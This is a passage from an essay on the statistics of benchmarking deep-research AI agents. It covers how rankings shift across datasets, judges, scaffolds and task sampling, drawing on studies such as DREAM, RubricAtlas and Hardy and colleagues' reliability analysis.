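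The gap between two systems can also change without reversing their order. LangChain leads Smolagents on citation integrity by 12.0 points on DeepResearch Bench, 2.2 on LiveResearchBench and 17.8 on ResearchRubrics. Smolagents' lead in reasoning is about 10 points on the first two datasets and 14 on ResearchRubrics. Its reports were also longest on ResearchRubrics, averaging 3,735 words compared with 3,000 to 3,100 on the other two, so length may explain part of the larger lead there. The other two agents averaged between 1,400 and 1,800 words on all three datasets.

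In DREAM's results, two agents rarely swap places between datasets. On DeepResearch Bench, Tongyi comes first for writing, 0.26 points ahead of LangChain, and for factuality, 0.94 points ahead of Smolagents. Smolagents leads on both metrics on the other two datasets. Ben Avraham and colleagues cite Tongyi's two first places as a sign that behaviour may depend on the dataset, but with 50 tasks and leads of less than a point, those results may be due to chance. On the other four metrics, no two agents swap places, although Smolagents and Tongyi tie at zero for domain authoritativeness on ResearchRubrics.

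When two systems do change places, the number of tasks in each dataset can decide which one has the higher average. Suppose system P beats system Q by 10 points on consumer questions and loses by 6 points on technical ones. With 50 consumer tasks and 100 technical tasks, Q has the higher average by 0.7 points. With 100 consumer tasks and 50 technical ones, P wins by 4.7. In general, P wins if:

Share of consumer tasks > Q's lead on technical tasks ÷ (P's lead on consumer tasks + Q's lead on technical tasks)

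Here the threshold is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5 per cent. By the same formula, Tongyi would beat Smolagents on average factuality across DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics only if DeepResearch Bench supplied 78 per cent of the tasks. It supplies a third of them, so small changes in the number of tasks would not overturn Smolagents' lead.

### Results from two developers

DREAM applies the same metrics and judge to all its datasets, so only the tasks change. Most published comparisons use each benchmark's own grading, so the metrics and often the judge change along with the tasks. Rankings are likely to reverse more often in these comparisons, and the causes are harder to identify.

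*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models trained for deep research and compares them with other open models on eight benchmarks, two of which involve writing reports.

| System | DeepResearch Bench | Rank | LiveResearchBench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST-35B | 48.2 | 1 | 68.2 | 2 |
| QUEST-30B | 45.3 | 2 | 74.1 | 1 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 40.5 | 3 | 56.3 | 4 |
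| OpenResearcher | 35.4 | 4 | 61.3 | 3 |

Two of the six pairs of agents switch order between the benchmarks, and neither pair is nearly tied on either one. QUEST-35B leads QUEST-30B by 2.9 points on DeepResearch Bench but trails it by 5.9 on LiveResearchBench. Tongyi leads OpenResearcher by 5.1 points on DeepResearch Bench but trails it by 5.0 on LiveResearchBench. Each benchmark has 100 tasks, so the two count equally in an average over all tasks, which puts QUEST-30B ahead of QUEST-35B by 59.7 to 58.2. QUEST-35B would lead if more than two thirds of the tasks came from DeepResearch Bench.

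Training probably explains some of the differences between benchmarks. Among the three models with about 30 billion parameters, Tongyi scores highest on three benchmarks that mostly test fact-finding. Xie and colleagues point out that its developers trained it on questions with a single answer. OpenResearcher scores highest only on BrowseComp-Plus, an offline benchmark that closely resembles its training data. QUEST-30B scores highest on the remaining four, including both report-writing benchmarks.

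The same explanation applies to QUEST. For open-ended tasks, Xie and colleagues trained their models with the four criteria that DeepResearch Bench uses, and scored reports with RACE's formula. A high score on DeepResearch Bench is therefore weaker evidence of general ability for QUEST than for a model trained another way. However, QUEST-30B also leads the other open models on LiveResearchBench, so the training helped on more than one benchmark.

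The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* compares Meituan's agent with three commercial ones on three public benchmarks and one of Meituan's own. Ranks are in brackets.

| System | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Meituan's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 (1) | 51.35 (1) | 79.83 (1) | 76.04 (2) |
| ChatGPT | 54.95 (2) | 47.16 (3) | 74.21 (2) | 76.59 (1) |
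| Claude | 53.43 (3) | 48.18 (2) | 72.91 (3) | 61.42 (3) |
| Gemini | 50.21 (4) | 46.72 (4) | 64.92 (4) | 42.49 (4) |

Compared with DeepResearch Bench, one of the six pairs of agents switches order on DeepResearch Bench II, one on Meituan's benchmark and none on ResearchRubrics. In each pair that switches, the lead is at most 1.5 points on either benchmark. The gaps change much more than the order. Gemini trails LongCat by about 5 points on the first two benchmarks, 15 on ResearchRubrics and 34 on Meituan's. ChatGPT leads Claude by 4.2 points on the technical report's average of the four scores, and 3.8 of those points come from Meituan's benchmark.

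The top system for a particular quality changes less from one dataset to another than the overall winner does. LongCat scores highest for analysis on all four benchmarks, whether the metric is called insight, analysis or synthesis, and ChatGPT scores highest for presentation on all four. The pattern is similar in DREAM, where Smolagents leads for coverage and reasoning on every dataset and LangChain leads on both citation metrics.

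The technical report also reproduces the official leaderboards of the two DeepResearch Bench versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent beats OpenAI's by 49.98 to 47.84 on the first version but loses by 39.98 to 43.00 on the second. GPT-5.5 graded both versions, so a change of judge cannot explain the reversal. Google's agent leads on analysis in both versions, but it falls behind on information recall and presentation in the second. Comprehensiveness under RACE and recall of specific facts from an expert article both measure coverage, but they evidently test different skills.

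Both sets of results come from developers comparing their own systems with rivals. Xie and colleagues ran OpenResearcher themselves on both report-writing benchmarks, and Tongyi on LiveResearchBench, so those systems' developers might have obtained different scores. In the LongCat comparison, the number of graded reports varies between systems, and Claude's overall ResearchRubrics score comes from an outside source that doesn't give results for each task. These weaknesses matter most for small leads, such as LongCat's 0.3 points over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench.

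Rankings of other kinds of agent vary even more between benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites a study of six very different agent benchmarks, in which rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

Rankings are more stable within a single benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used selected tasks from each of eight benchmarks to predict how agents would do on the whole benchmark. Predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 in every version of the test. Scores were harder to predict. The predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores in the easiest version, but 65 per cent when the scaffolds changed.

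### How much of a ranking is repeatable?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, study this question with generalizability theory, a statistical method from psychological and educational testing. A student's exam mark depends on the student's ability, the questions, the examiner and combinations of these, such as when a student gets a question on the one topic they revised. The method estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each source. For AI agents, the sources are the backbone model, the task, the scaffold, the benchmark and their interactions.

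Reliability is the share of variance that reflects what the test is supposed to measure:

Reliability = signal ÷ (signal + noise)

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the observed scores and the scores that unlimited testing would give. When the aim is to rank backbone models on one benchmark, the signal is the variance between models, and the noise is:

Noise = (model × task variance) ÷ number of tasks + (model × scaffold variance) ÷ number of scaffolds + remaining variance ÷ (number of tasks × number of scaffolds)

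Model × task variance arises when some tasks suit certain models better than others. Scaffolds can also favor certain models, which produces model × scaffold variance. A scaffold that helps every model equally adds no noise to the ranking because the order stays the same.

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all of these (29,923) come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that has tested 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. A model tested at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. The table shows the results for four of the nine benchmarks.

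| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA (questions with short answers) | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

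Across all nine benchmarks, the same runs give a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models. A good match between model and scaffold counts as signal when ranking systems, since a user would benefit from it, but as noise when ranking models, because it may disappear in another scaffold.

Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because extra tasks shrink only the terms in the formula that are divided by the number of tasks and leave the model × scaffold term unchanged. Online-Mind2Web has the most tasks of the four benchmarks in the table but by far the least reliable model ranking.

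GAIA is the most relevant of the nine to deep research because one of its two scaffolds is Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, which DREAM also tested. Even with unlimited tasks, GAIA's reliability for models would be only 0.325 with two scaffolds. This implies that the model × scaffold variance is about four times the variance between models, and that a reliability of 0.75 would require roughly a dozen scaffolds. A model that does well on GAIA in Hugging Face's scaffold may therefore do much worse in another scaffold.

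Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree if both ran the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95 per cent interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, is from nearly 0 to 0.58.

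The scaffold often affects which tasks a model solves more than how many. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 per cent probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar total scores and still suit different tasks. The LongCat results suggest that the benefit of a scaffold also depends on the benchmark. With the same model, replacing a simple scaffold with Meituan's current one added 5.9 points on DeepResearch Bench, 15.6 on DeepResearch Bench II and 11.6 on ResearchRubrics. However, RACE's formula makes the DeepResearch Bench gain look smaller.

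### What pooling benchmarks adds

Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, raises the estimated reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The variances that Hardy and colleagues estimated show why. They are about 0.61 between models, 0.27 for model × benchmark, 0.13 for model × scaffold, and 0.30 for the combination of all three. With a single scaffold and so many tasks that they add no noise, the calculation is:

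One benchmark: 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

Nine benchmarks: 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.27 ÷ 9 + 0.13 + 0.30 ÷ 9) = 0.76

These figures are slightly higher than the published ones because they leave out the noise from individual tasks. The same calculation gives about 0.66 for three benchmarks, so the first few additions bring most of the improvement.

Pooling can also save money. Running the full set of nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from the full set.

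Some benchmarks add more information than others. CORE-Bench Hard separates the models best, and removing it damaged the pooled ranking more than removing any other benchmark did. Adding a benchmark that barely distinguishes between systems would help much less than the formula predicts, because the formula treats all benchmarks as equally informative.

A plain average may also be a poor way to pool them. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models in two ways, by plain average benchmark score and by estimates of each model's ability that adjust for tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks. They compared both rankings with results on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.46 for the plain average and 0.79 for the adjusted estimates. The adjusted ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the differences was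 clearly larger than expected by chance.

The exact figures do not transfer to deep research reports. The tasks behind them are mostly pass-or-fail, in fields such as programming, web navigation and customer service, so the statistical model has no term for a judge who grades the same report differently on another occasion. Reliability also depends on which models are compared, because a group of similarly strong models is harder to rank than a mixed one, even on an excellent benchmark. The general point about scaffolds probably does apply, since each of DREAM's three agents combines one model with one scaffold. Even a perfectly repeatable ranking of them would not show whether an agent's position was due to its model or its scaffold.

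### A general ranking or a specific one

Pooling results across benchmarks makes a ranking more stable because it treats a system's special strength on one benchmark as noise. That is reasonable for someone who needs an agent for many kinds of work, but it can hide the strength that matters most to someone with only one kind of task.

The variances from Hardy and colleagues give a rough idea of how much predictive value a ranking loses when applied to another dataset. If the aim is to rank models for one benchmark's kind of task, the model × benchmark variance counts as signal, and the reliability of that single benchmark rises from 0.47 to 0.67. A ranking pooled from nine other benchmarks would reach only about 0.53 as a predictor of performance on that kind of task, though it is better evidence of general ability.

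An example from Xie and colleagues shows how an average across benchmarks can mislead. DR Tulu, a small open model, scores 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench, ahead of Tongyi's 40.5. On Mind2Web 2, where an answer has to meet explicit conditions and support them with citations, DR Tulu succeeds on 1.6 per cent of tasks and Tongyi on 16.7 per cent. Averaging the two benchmarks puts Tongyi ahead, 28.6 to 23.6, but DR Tulu would be the better choice for someone who only wants the kind of report that DeepResearch Bench rewards.

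But it can be hard to tell which benchmark is closer to one's own work. DeepResearch Bench and LiveResearchBench both require long research reports, yet Tongyi and OpenResearcher swap places between them. A user who can't tell which is closer has little reason to prefer either ranking, and the pooled ranking is probably the safer guide.

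## How much of a difference in scores comes from the judge or from chance?

All the DREAM scores so far come from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ben Avraham and colleagues repeated the grading for the 50 DeepResearch Bench tasks with two other judges, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The table shows three of the six metrics and the unweighted mean of all six, calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Agent | Writing | Domain authoritativeness | Reasoning | Plain mean |
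|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | LangChain | 63.69 | 86.32 | 53.34 | **54.8** |
| | Smolagents | 63.30 | 9.44 | 63.68 | 45.1 |
| | Tongyi | 63.95 | 0.00 | 40.56 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek | LangChain | 66.19 | 86.14 | 67.68 | **58.1** |
| | Smolagents | 67.10 | 60.72 | 71.89 | 55.6 |
| | Tongyi | 65.27 | 6.22 | 56.20 | 40.4 |
| Kimi | LangChain | 61.90 | 84.63 | 57.50 | **55.2** |
| | Smolagents | 64.43 | 13.30 | 63.00 | 45.4 |
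| | Tongyi | 58.82 | 0.00 | 43.27 | 35.8 |

Ben Avraham and colleagues conclude that the rankings are highly robust. The three judges put the agents in the same order on five of the six metrics. On writing quality, Claude's order is the exact reverse of the other two judges', although its three scores are within 0.7 points of each other.

A composite also depends on the size of the gaps between agents, which is much less stable across judges. LangChain leads Smolagents on the plain mean by 9.7 points with Claude and 9.8 with Kimi, but by only 2.5 with DeepSeek, mainly because Smolagents' domain authoritativeness score is far higher with DeepSeek. If the four groups of criteria have equal weight, even the winner depends on the judge. LangChain leads by 1.7 points with Claude and 2.0 with Kimi, while Smolagents leads by 1.2 with DeepSeek.

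The judges seem to rate websites similarly, since LangChain's domain authoritativeness hardly changes between them. They probably differ in what they count as a citation. If Smolagents' sources were as reputable as LangChain's, its scores would imply that about 11 per cent of its reports contained citations with Claude as judge, 16 per cent with Kimi and 70 per cent with DeepSeek. Tongyi's reports on these tasks contain no citations, yet DeepSeek gives them 6.22. Perhaps DeepSeek counts websites that a report names without linking to them. A stricter definition of a citation might remove most of this difference.

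Results from different judges should not be compared, because the difference between judges can be larger than the difference between agents. On reasoning, Claude scores Smolagents 10 points above LangChain, but DeepSeek scores LangChain 14 points higher than Claude does. If DeepSeek had graded LangChain and Claude had graded Smolagents, LangChain would have scored higher.

The Claude judge may favour Smolagents, which runs on a related model, Claude Opus 4.6. Smolagents' lead over LangChain in reasoning is about twice as large with Claude as with the other judges. But Claude is also the only judge that ranks Smolagents last for writing, so the evidence of favouritism is mixed.

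### Errors that cancel out

A composite can stay almost the same even when two judges disagree strongly. For *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 graded the same reports, all written by Gemini models. The last column is the change in a component's score multiplied by that component's weight.

| Component | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
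| Writing and structure | 20% | 61.89 | 45.82 | −3.2 |
| Support from cited sources | 30% | 28.39 | 39.87 | +3.4 |
| Accuracy about the task's images | 20% | 38.57 | 26.42 | −2.4 |
| Match between the report's images and text | 30% | 29.44 | 29.53 | 0.0 |
| Published total | 100% | 36.76 | 37.06 | +0.3 |

GPT-5.2 gives much lower scores for writing and much higher scores for citations, and the two effects almost cancel out. However, the published total doesn't quite match the components and weights in the table, which imply a drop of 2.2 points, from 37.4 to 35.3. The published figures would match if both totals used the same verdicts on the task's images.

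The errors cancel out only for reports with a similar balance of strengths. On average, GPT-5.2 lowered writing scores by 26 per cent and raised citation scores by 40 per cent. If it changed every score by those percentages, a system with 80 for writing and 10 for citations would lose 2.9 points overall, while one with 50 for each would gain 3.5. Changing the judge would therefore shift the gap between the two systems by more than 6 points.

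In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 each graded the same 120 reports, written by six systems on 20 tasks. All three judges ranked the same system first but ordered the others differently. Gemini and GPT-5.4 disagreed on the order of 4 of the 15 pairs of systems, GPT-5.4 and Grok on 3, and Gemini and Grok on 1. The judges did not consistently favour their own model family. Compared with the average of the other two judges, Gemini scored Gemini reports 3.4 points lower and GPT-5.4 scored GPT reports 2.5 points lower, while Grok scored Grok reports 1.6 points higher.

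Small changes to the weights had less effect. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* moved 10 percentage points of weight from one main component to another, testing all six possible shifts. The top three of the 28 systems stayed the same, and the rank correlation with the official order was at least 0.96. Weighting the components equally swapped the top two systems, which were 1.2 points apart. These figures are approximate because they combine scores from separate runs.

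Judges also score the same report differently when they grade it again. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each of 54 reports five times. The reliability of its scores (intraclass correlation) was 0.71 for the total, 0.97 for the report's own images and 0.88 for citations, but only 0.30 for writing and 0.27 for accuracy about the task's images. On that last check, two gradings of the same report agreed on pass or fail 73 per cent of the time.

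The low figure for writing may partly reflect how similar the reports were, since one model wrote them all. Relative to their average, writing scores varied no more between gradings than the total did. Testers can reduce this noise by averaging several gradings. If r is the correlation for one grading, the correlation for an average of k gradings is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging five gradings would raise the total's correlation from 0.71 to about 0.92, at five times the cost.

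### Where judges agree

*RubricAtlas* provides the best evidence that a ranking can stay nearly the same when the judge changes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna each graded 989 reports on Chinese financial topics, written by ten agents. GPT-6-luna's scores were 8.0 points lower on average, but the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.87, meaning only 3 of the 45 pairs of agents switched order. The agents in each of those three pairs were at most two points apart in DeepSeek's scores.

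The two judges, DeepSeek and GPT-6-luna, agreed on 85 per cent of 81,469 yes-or-no checks, such as whether a report compares a company with named competitors. They agreed far less about faults in the reasoning, which they looked for using ten general rules, such as one against overstated causal claims. DeepSeek found 11,956 violations of these rules and GPT-6-luna found 6,719. On the rule about whether a source is qualified to support a claim, DeepSeek found 341 violations and GPT-6-luna found 25, with only 8 in common. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 for the yes-or-no checks but had a median of 0.16 for the ten rules.

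The choice of judge therefore probably affects analysis scores more than coverage scores. Across DREAM's three judges, for example, each agent's coverage score varied by 4 to 8 points and its reasoning score by 9 to 16.

The two judges in *RubricAtlas* also differed in how much their scores rose with report length. A report twice as long as another on the same task scored about 6 points higher with DeepSeek and 4 points higher with GPT-6-luna, so agents that write long reports do relatively better with DeepSeek. However, padding 30 reports with irrelevant or repeated text did not noticeably raise either judge's scores, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about 3 points.

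### Agreement with people

Judges that agree with each other can still disagree with human readers. Du and colleagues' annotators graded 300 pairs of reports. RACE preferred the same report as the annotators 71.3 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 68.4 per cent of the time and would have agreed with a random choice half the time.

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* reports similar figures, with 73.5 per cent agreement between its score and people, and 69.8 per cent between people. This doesn't mean the judge is more reliable than a person, because the score was compared with the majority verdict of three annotators, which is less erratic than one annotator's opinion. In a later pilot with 20 pairs, where people could also call a tie, the score matched their verdict only 40 per cent of the time.

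*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study that uses ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. The benchmark's composite score averages four metrics: coverage, relevance and two measures of how well citations support claims. Five experts read reports from six systems, three at a time, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference. Each group of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 groups produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged every pair.

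The experts agreed with each other on 55.0 per cent of the pairs, and the composite matched their judgments on 51.6 per cent. These figures are lower than RACE's partly because the experts could award ties, and a tie from one expert and a win from the other counted as a disagreement. If such cases received half credit, the experts' agreement would be 82.9 per cent. The overall rankings also differed.

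| System | Experts' rank | Composite's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA with a small fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Four of the 15 pairs of systems are ranked in opposite order, and three of those pairs include Elicit. Hwang and colleagues converted all the reports to one format, which may have made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts.

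Using a different judge would not have helped much. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the grading with six judges, agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5 and 57.1 per cent, although the judges' scores correlated strongly with each other (0.73 to 0.92).

Agreement also depends heavily on which systems are in the test.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between composite and experts |
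|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong and one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |

A benchmark can therefore show high agreement with people simply because its study included some obviously bad systems. We can learn little from that agreement about whether the score can separate two good systems, which is usually what leaderboard readers want to know.

Experts disagree partly because they have different priorities. One expert cared mostly about relevance and coverage, while another cared more about relevance and citation support. No single set of weights could reproduce both experts' choices.

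The experts' knowledge of the subject may also affect how often the composite matches their preferences. It matched them in 65.0 per cent of 60 pairs when they chose questions close to their own field, and in 57.3 per cent of 75 pairs when they wrote questions about their own research. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but judges may also be better at predicting the preferences of general readers than those of specialists.

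For other kinds of agent, replacing human annotators with an LLM judge can change which agent ranks first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reanalysed 1,302 recorded attempts by four web agents. The agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate when experts judged the attempts, but the agent running on GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

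### Chance in the choice of tasks

Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that people might ask. If two agents answer the same tasks, testers can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task and average the differences. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference is roughly:

Average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of tasks)

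Suppose agent A beats agent B by an average of 2 points on 100 tasks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4. Because it includes zero, the test does not establish that A is better. With the same standard deviation, the test would need about 140 tasks to exclude zero for a 2-point lead, and about 550 for a 1-point lead.

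Using the same tasks for both agents helps because a hard task is usually hard for both. If each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.68, the variance of the differences is:

15² + 15² − 2 × 0.68 × 15 × 15 = 144 = 12²

If A and B had answered different tasks, the standard deviation would be 21.2 instead of 12, and the interval would widen to between −2.2 and 6.2.

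For the same reason, the interval for the difference between two agents' scores is a better guide than whether their separate intervals overlap. In *RubricAtlas*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.5 ± 4.3 and GLM-5.3 scored 57.5 ± 4.1 on 98 tasks. The difference between them is 2.0 ± 2.7, a narrower interval that still includes zero.

DREAM's tables give no confidence intervals. If the differences between its agents also had a standard deviation of 12, the interval on the 50 DeepResearch Bench tasks would be ± 3.3 points. Tongyi's 0.9-point lead over Smolagents for factuality would be well within that interval, so it could easily be due to chance. All three judges put Tongyi ahead, but they graded the same 50 tasks, which may happen to favor Tongyi. LangChain's 9.7-point lead on the plain mean would be well outside the interval.

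### More runs or more tasks

An agent may find different pages and write a different report when it repeats a task, and the judge may grade the same report differently. Repeating the test averages out this kind of chance but not the luck involved in choosing the tasks:

Variance of the average difference = task variance ÷ tasks + run variance ÷ (tasks × runs)

Run variance comes from chance differences between repeated reports and gradings, while task variance comes from the differences that remain because some tasks suit one agent better. In the example, suppose that tasks account for 100 of the total variance of 144 and runs account for 44. Running each of the 100 tasks five times would reduce the standard error from 1.2 to 1.04, while running 500 tasks once each would reduce it to 0.54. Both options require 500 reports from each agent. Even unlimited runs of the same 100 tasks could not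 bring the standard error below 1.0.

The regrading results in *RubricAtlas* suggest that noise from the judge matters little when a benchmark averages scores over many tasks. When DeepSeek regraded 100 reports, the estimated error was 4.1 points for a single report but 0.42 for a system's average over 98 tasks.

Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much a single test could mislead. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 75 tasks from unfinished research projects, such as repairing a script or revising a paper, and ran each task three times. A model succeeded at a task only if it passed every check. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded on an average of 66.2 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9 per cent, with standard deviations between rounds of 5.4 and 4.3 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max were only 1.8 points apart, with standard deviations of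 about 4, so a single round could easily have reversed their order.

Adding runs or tasks won't correct a biased judge. If a judge favours long reports, it does so on every task, so a larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

### Close ranks on a leaderboard

A leaderboard of ten systems involves 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten systems were equally good, separate 95 per cent intervals for these comparisons would still show a difference in about two of them on average. Simultaneous intervals are wider, to limit the chance of even one false difference across all 45 comparisons.

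Huang applied both methods to the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix 500 real software problems. The problems come from 12 software projects, which Huang weighted equally. To count as a clear winner, an entry had to lead by at least 2 points, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate intervals, 5 of the 45 pairs had a clear winner regardless of the weighting, one pair's result depended on the weighting, and 39 were unresolved. With simultaneous intervals, none of the 45 differences could be distinguished from zero.

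Equal weighting probably made the test stricter, because a project with few tasks counted as much as one with many, so the original scores might separate a few more pairs. The top ten are also close together because they were selected for high scores, so the result doesn't mean the whole leaderboard is uninformative. On a benchmark of questions about data, 10 of 28 pairs were unresolved.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks that grade research reports, though none of the benchmarks in that analysis does. LongCat leads ChatGPT by 0.3 points on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. For a 95 per cent interval around that lead to exclude zero, the differences between their scores on individual tasks would need a standard deviation below about 1.5 points, and it is probably much larger.

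## What must be held equal when open-source agents are compared?

For DREAM, Ben Avraham and colleagues ran LangChain's scaffold on GPT-5, Smolagents on Claude Opus 4.6, and Tongyi Deep Research on Alibaba's own model. The results can help someone choose among those three combinations, but they can't show which scaffold is best, because no two scaffolds ran on the same model.

Smolagents' lead over LangChain in reasoning quality (69.2 to 57.3), for example, combines three unknown quantities:

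Gap = effect of the model + effect of the scaffold + effect of how well each scaffold suits its model

The table gives three explanations that fit the published scores equally well, with the scores that two untested systems would get under each.

| Explanation | LangChain on Claude | Smolagents on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model matters | 69.2 | 57.3 |
| Only the scaffold matters | 57.3 | 69.2 |
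| Claude is the better model, but LangChain's scaffold is 5 points better | 74.2 | 52.3 |

If the last explanation is right, a developer who keeps the same model and switches from LangChain to Smolagents because of DREAM's ranking will lose five points.

Testing the two missing systems would distinguish between the explanations. If Smolagents' scaffold had a similar lead with both models, the average of the two leads would be a good estimate of the scaffold's effect. If the leads were very different, the scaffold would suit one model better than the other. Testing all four systems on DREAM's 231 tasks would take 924 reports, compared with 462 for two systems. Testing all nine combinations of three models and three scaffolds would take 2,079 reports, compared with 693 for three systems.

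### Designs for different questions

The right design depends on what the reader has to decide.

| Decision | Design | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which scaffold to build on | One model in several scaffolds | Whether the order holds with another model |
| Which model to put in a scaffold | Several models in one scaffold | Whether the order holds in another scaffold |
| Which agent to use today | Each system as its makers ship it | Why the winner won |

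DREAM is closest to the last design but doesn't quite fit it. Tongyi comes with its own model, but the other two scaffolds let users choose a model, so the testers chose GPT-5 and Claude themselves.

*FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the other two designs to study financial research. Its benchmark has 400 questions, each with a cut-off date and a list of criteria. Every system searches the same collection of more than 100 million web articles, and the search tool hides anything published after the cut-off. The simple loop in the table gives a model one search tool and up to 30 steps.

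| Scaffold, running Gemini 3 Flash | Score | Model, in the simple loop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTD-DR | 31.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-Researcher | 30.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.2 |
| Simple loop | 30.2 | GPT-5.5 | 31.8 |
| deepagents | 28.1 | GLM-5 | 30.4 |
| OpenClaw | 27.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2 |
| STORM | 27.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.9 |
| | | Qwen3-235B | 26.8 |
| | | Gemma 4 26B | 25.7 |
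| | | gpt-oss-120b | 18.7 |

Changing the scaffold moved the score by at most 4.1 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 15.4 points (8.4 excluding the weakest model). Three of the five elaborate scaffolds scored lower than the simple loop. TTD-DR scored 1.3 points higher, but each system ran only once and the standard errors are around 0.7, so even that lead is uncertain.

The choice of scaffold can still matter. Xiao and colleagues also built a scaffold for financial research, with tools for tasks such as valuation and risk analysis. Qwen3.6-27B scored 32.4 with this scaffold and 25.3 with search alone, a gain larger than the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in the simple loop. But the same team built the benchmark, so the scaffold may fit it unusually well. The small differences among the other scaffolds may also be particular to Gemini 3 Flash, since Hardy and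 colleagues found that scaffolds often work better with certain models.

Giving every system the same tools can be unfair. Tongyi's developers trained its model to use live web search, but here it had to work with a fixed collection. It scored 28.2, below two general-purpose open models in the simple loop. Xiao and colleagues attribute such results to the change of tools, which is plausible but hard to confirm without testing the models with their original tools. They also note that specially trained models tend to write plain answers with few citations, while only claims with a source can earn the top mark under their rubric.

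### How much of a better score is budget?

*DRBench Pro* compares LangChain's scaffold with a simple one on 24 tasks, with both running DeepSeek V4 Flash. The benchmark measures how much of a topic a report covers, using criteria drawn from Wikipedia. Each task's overall score is the geometric mean of breadth, which is coverage of the main directions of research, and depth, which is how far the report follows chains of related facts.

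| Average per task | LangChain | Simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 57.11 | 45.43 |
| Breadth | 51.98 | 45.49 |
| Depth | 63.29 | 46.48 |
| Successful searches | 133.7 | 9.9 |
| Words in the report | 7,130 | 1,437 |

LangChain leads the simple scaffold by 11.7 points, but it also made over 13 times as many searches and wrote five times as many words. The simple scaffold couldn't have made nearly as many searches, because its rules allow at most 12 per task. LangChain also searched the live web through Tavily, a commercial search service, while the simple scaffold searched a July 2026 copy of Wikipedia. The criteria come from Wikipedia, so searching it may have helped the simple scaffold.

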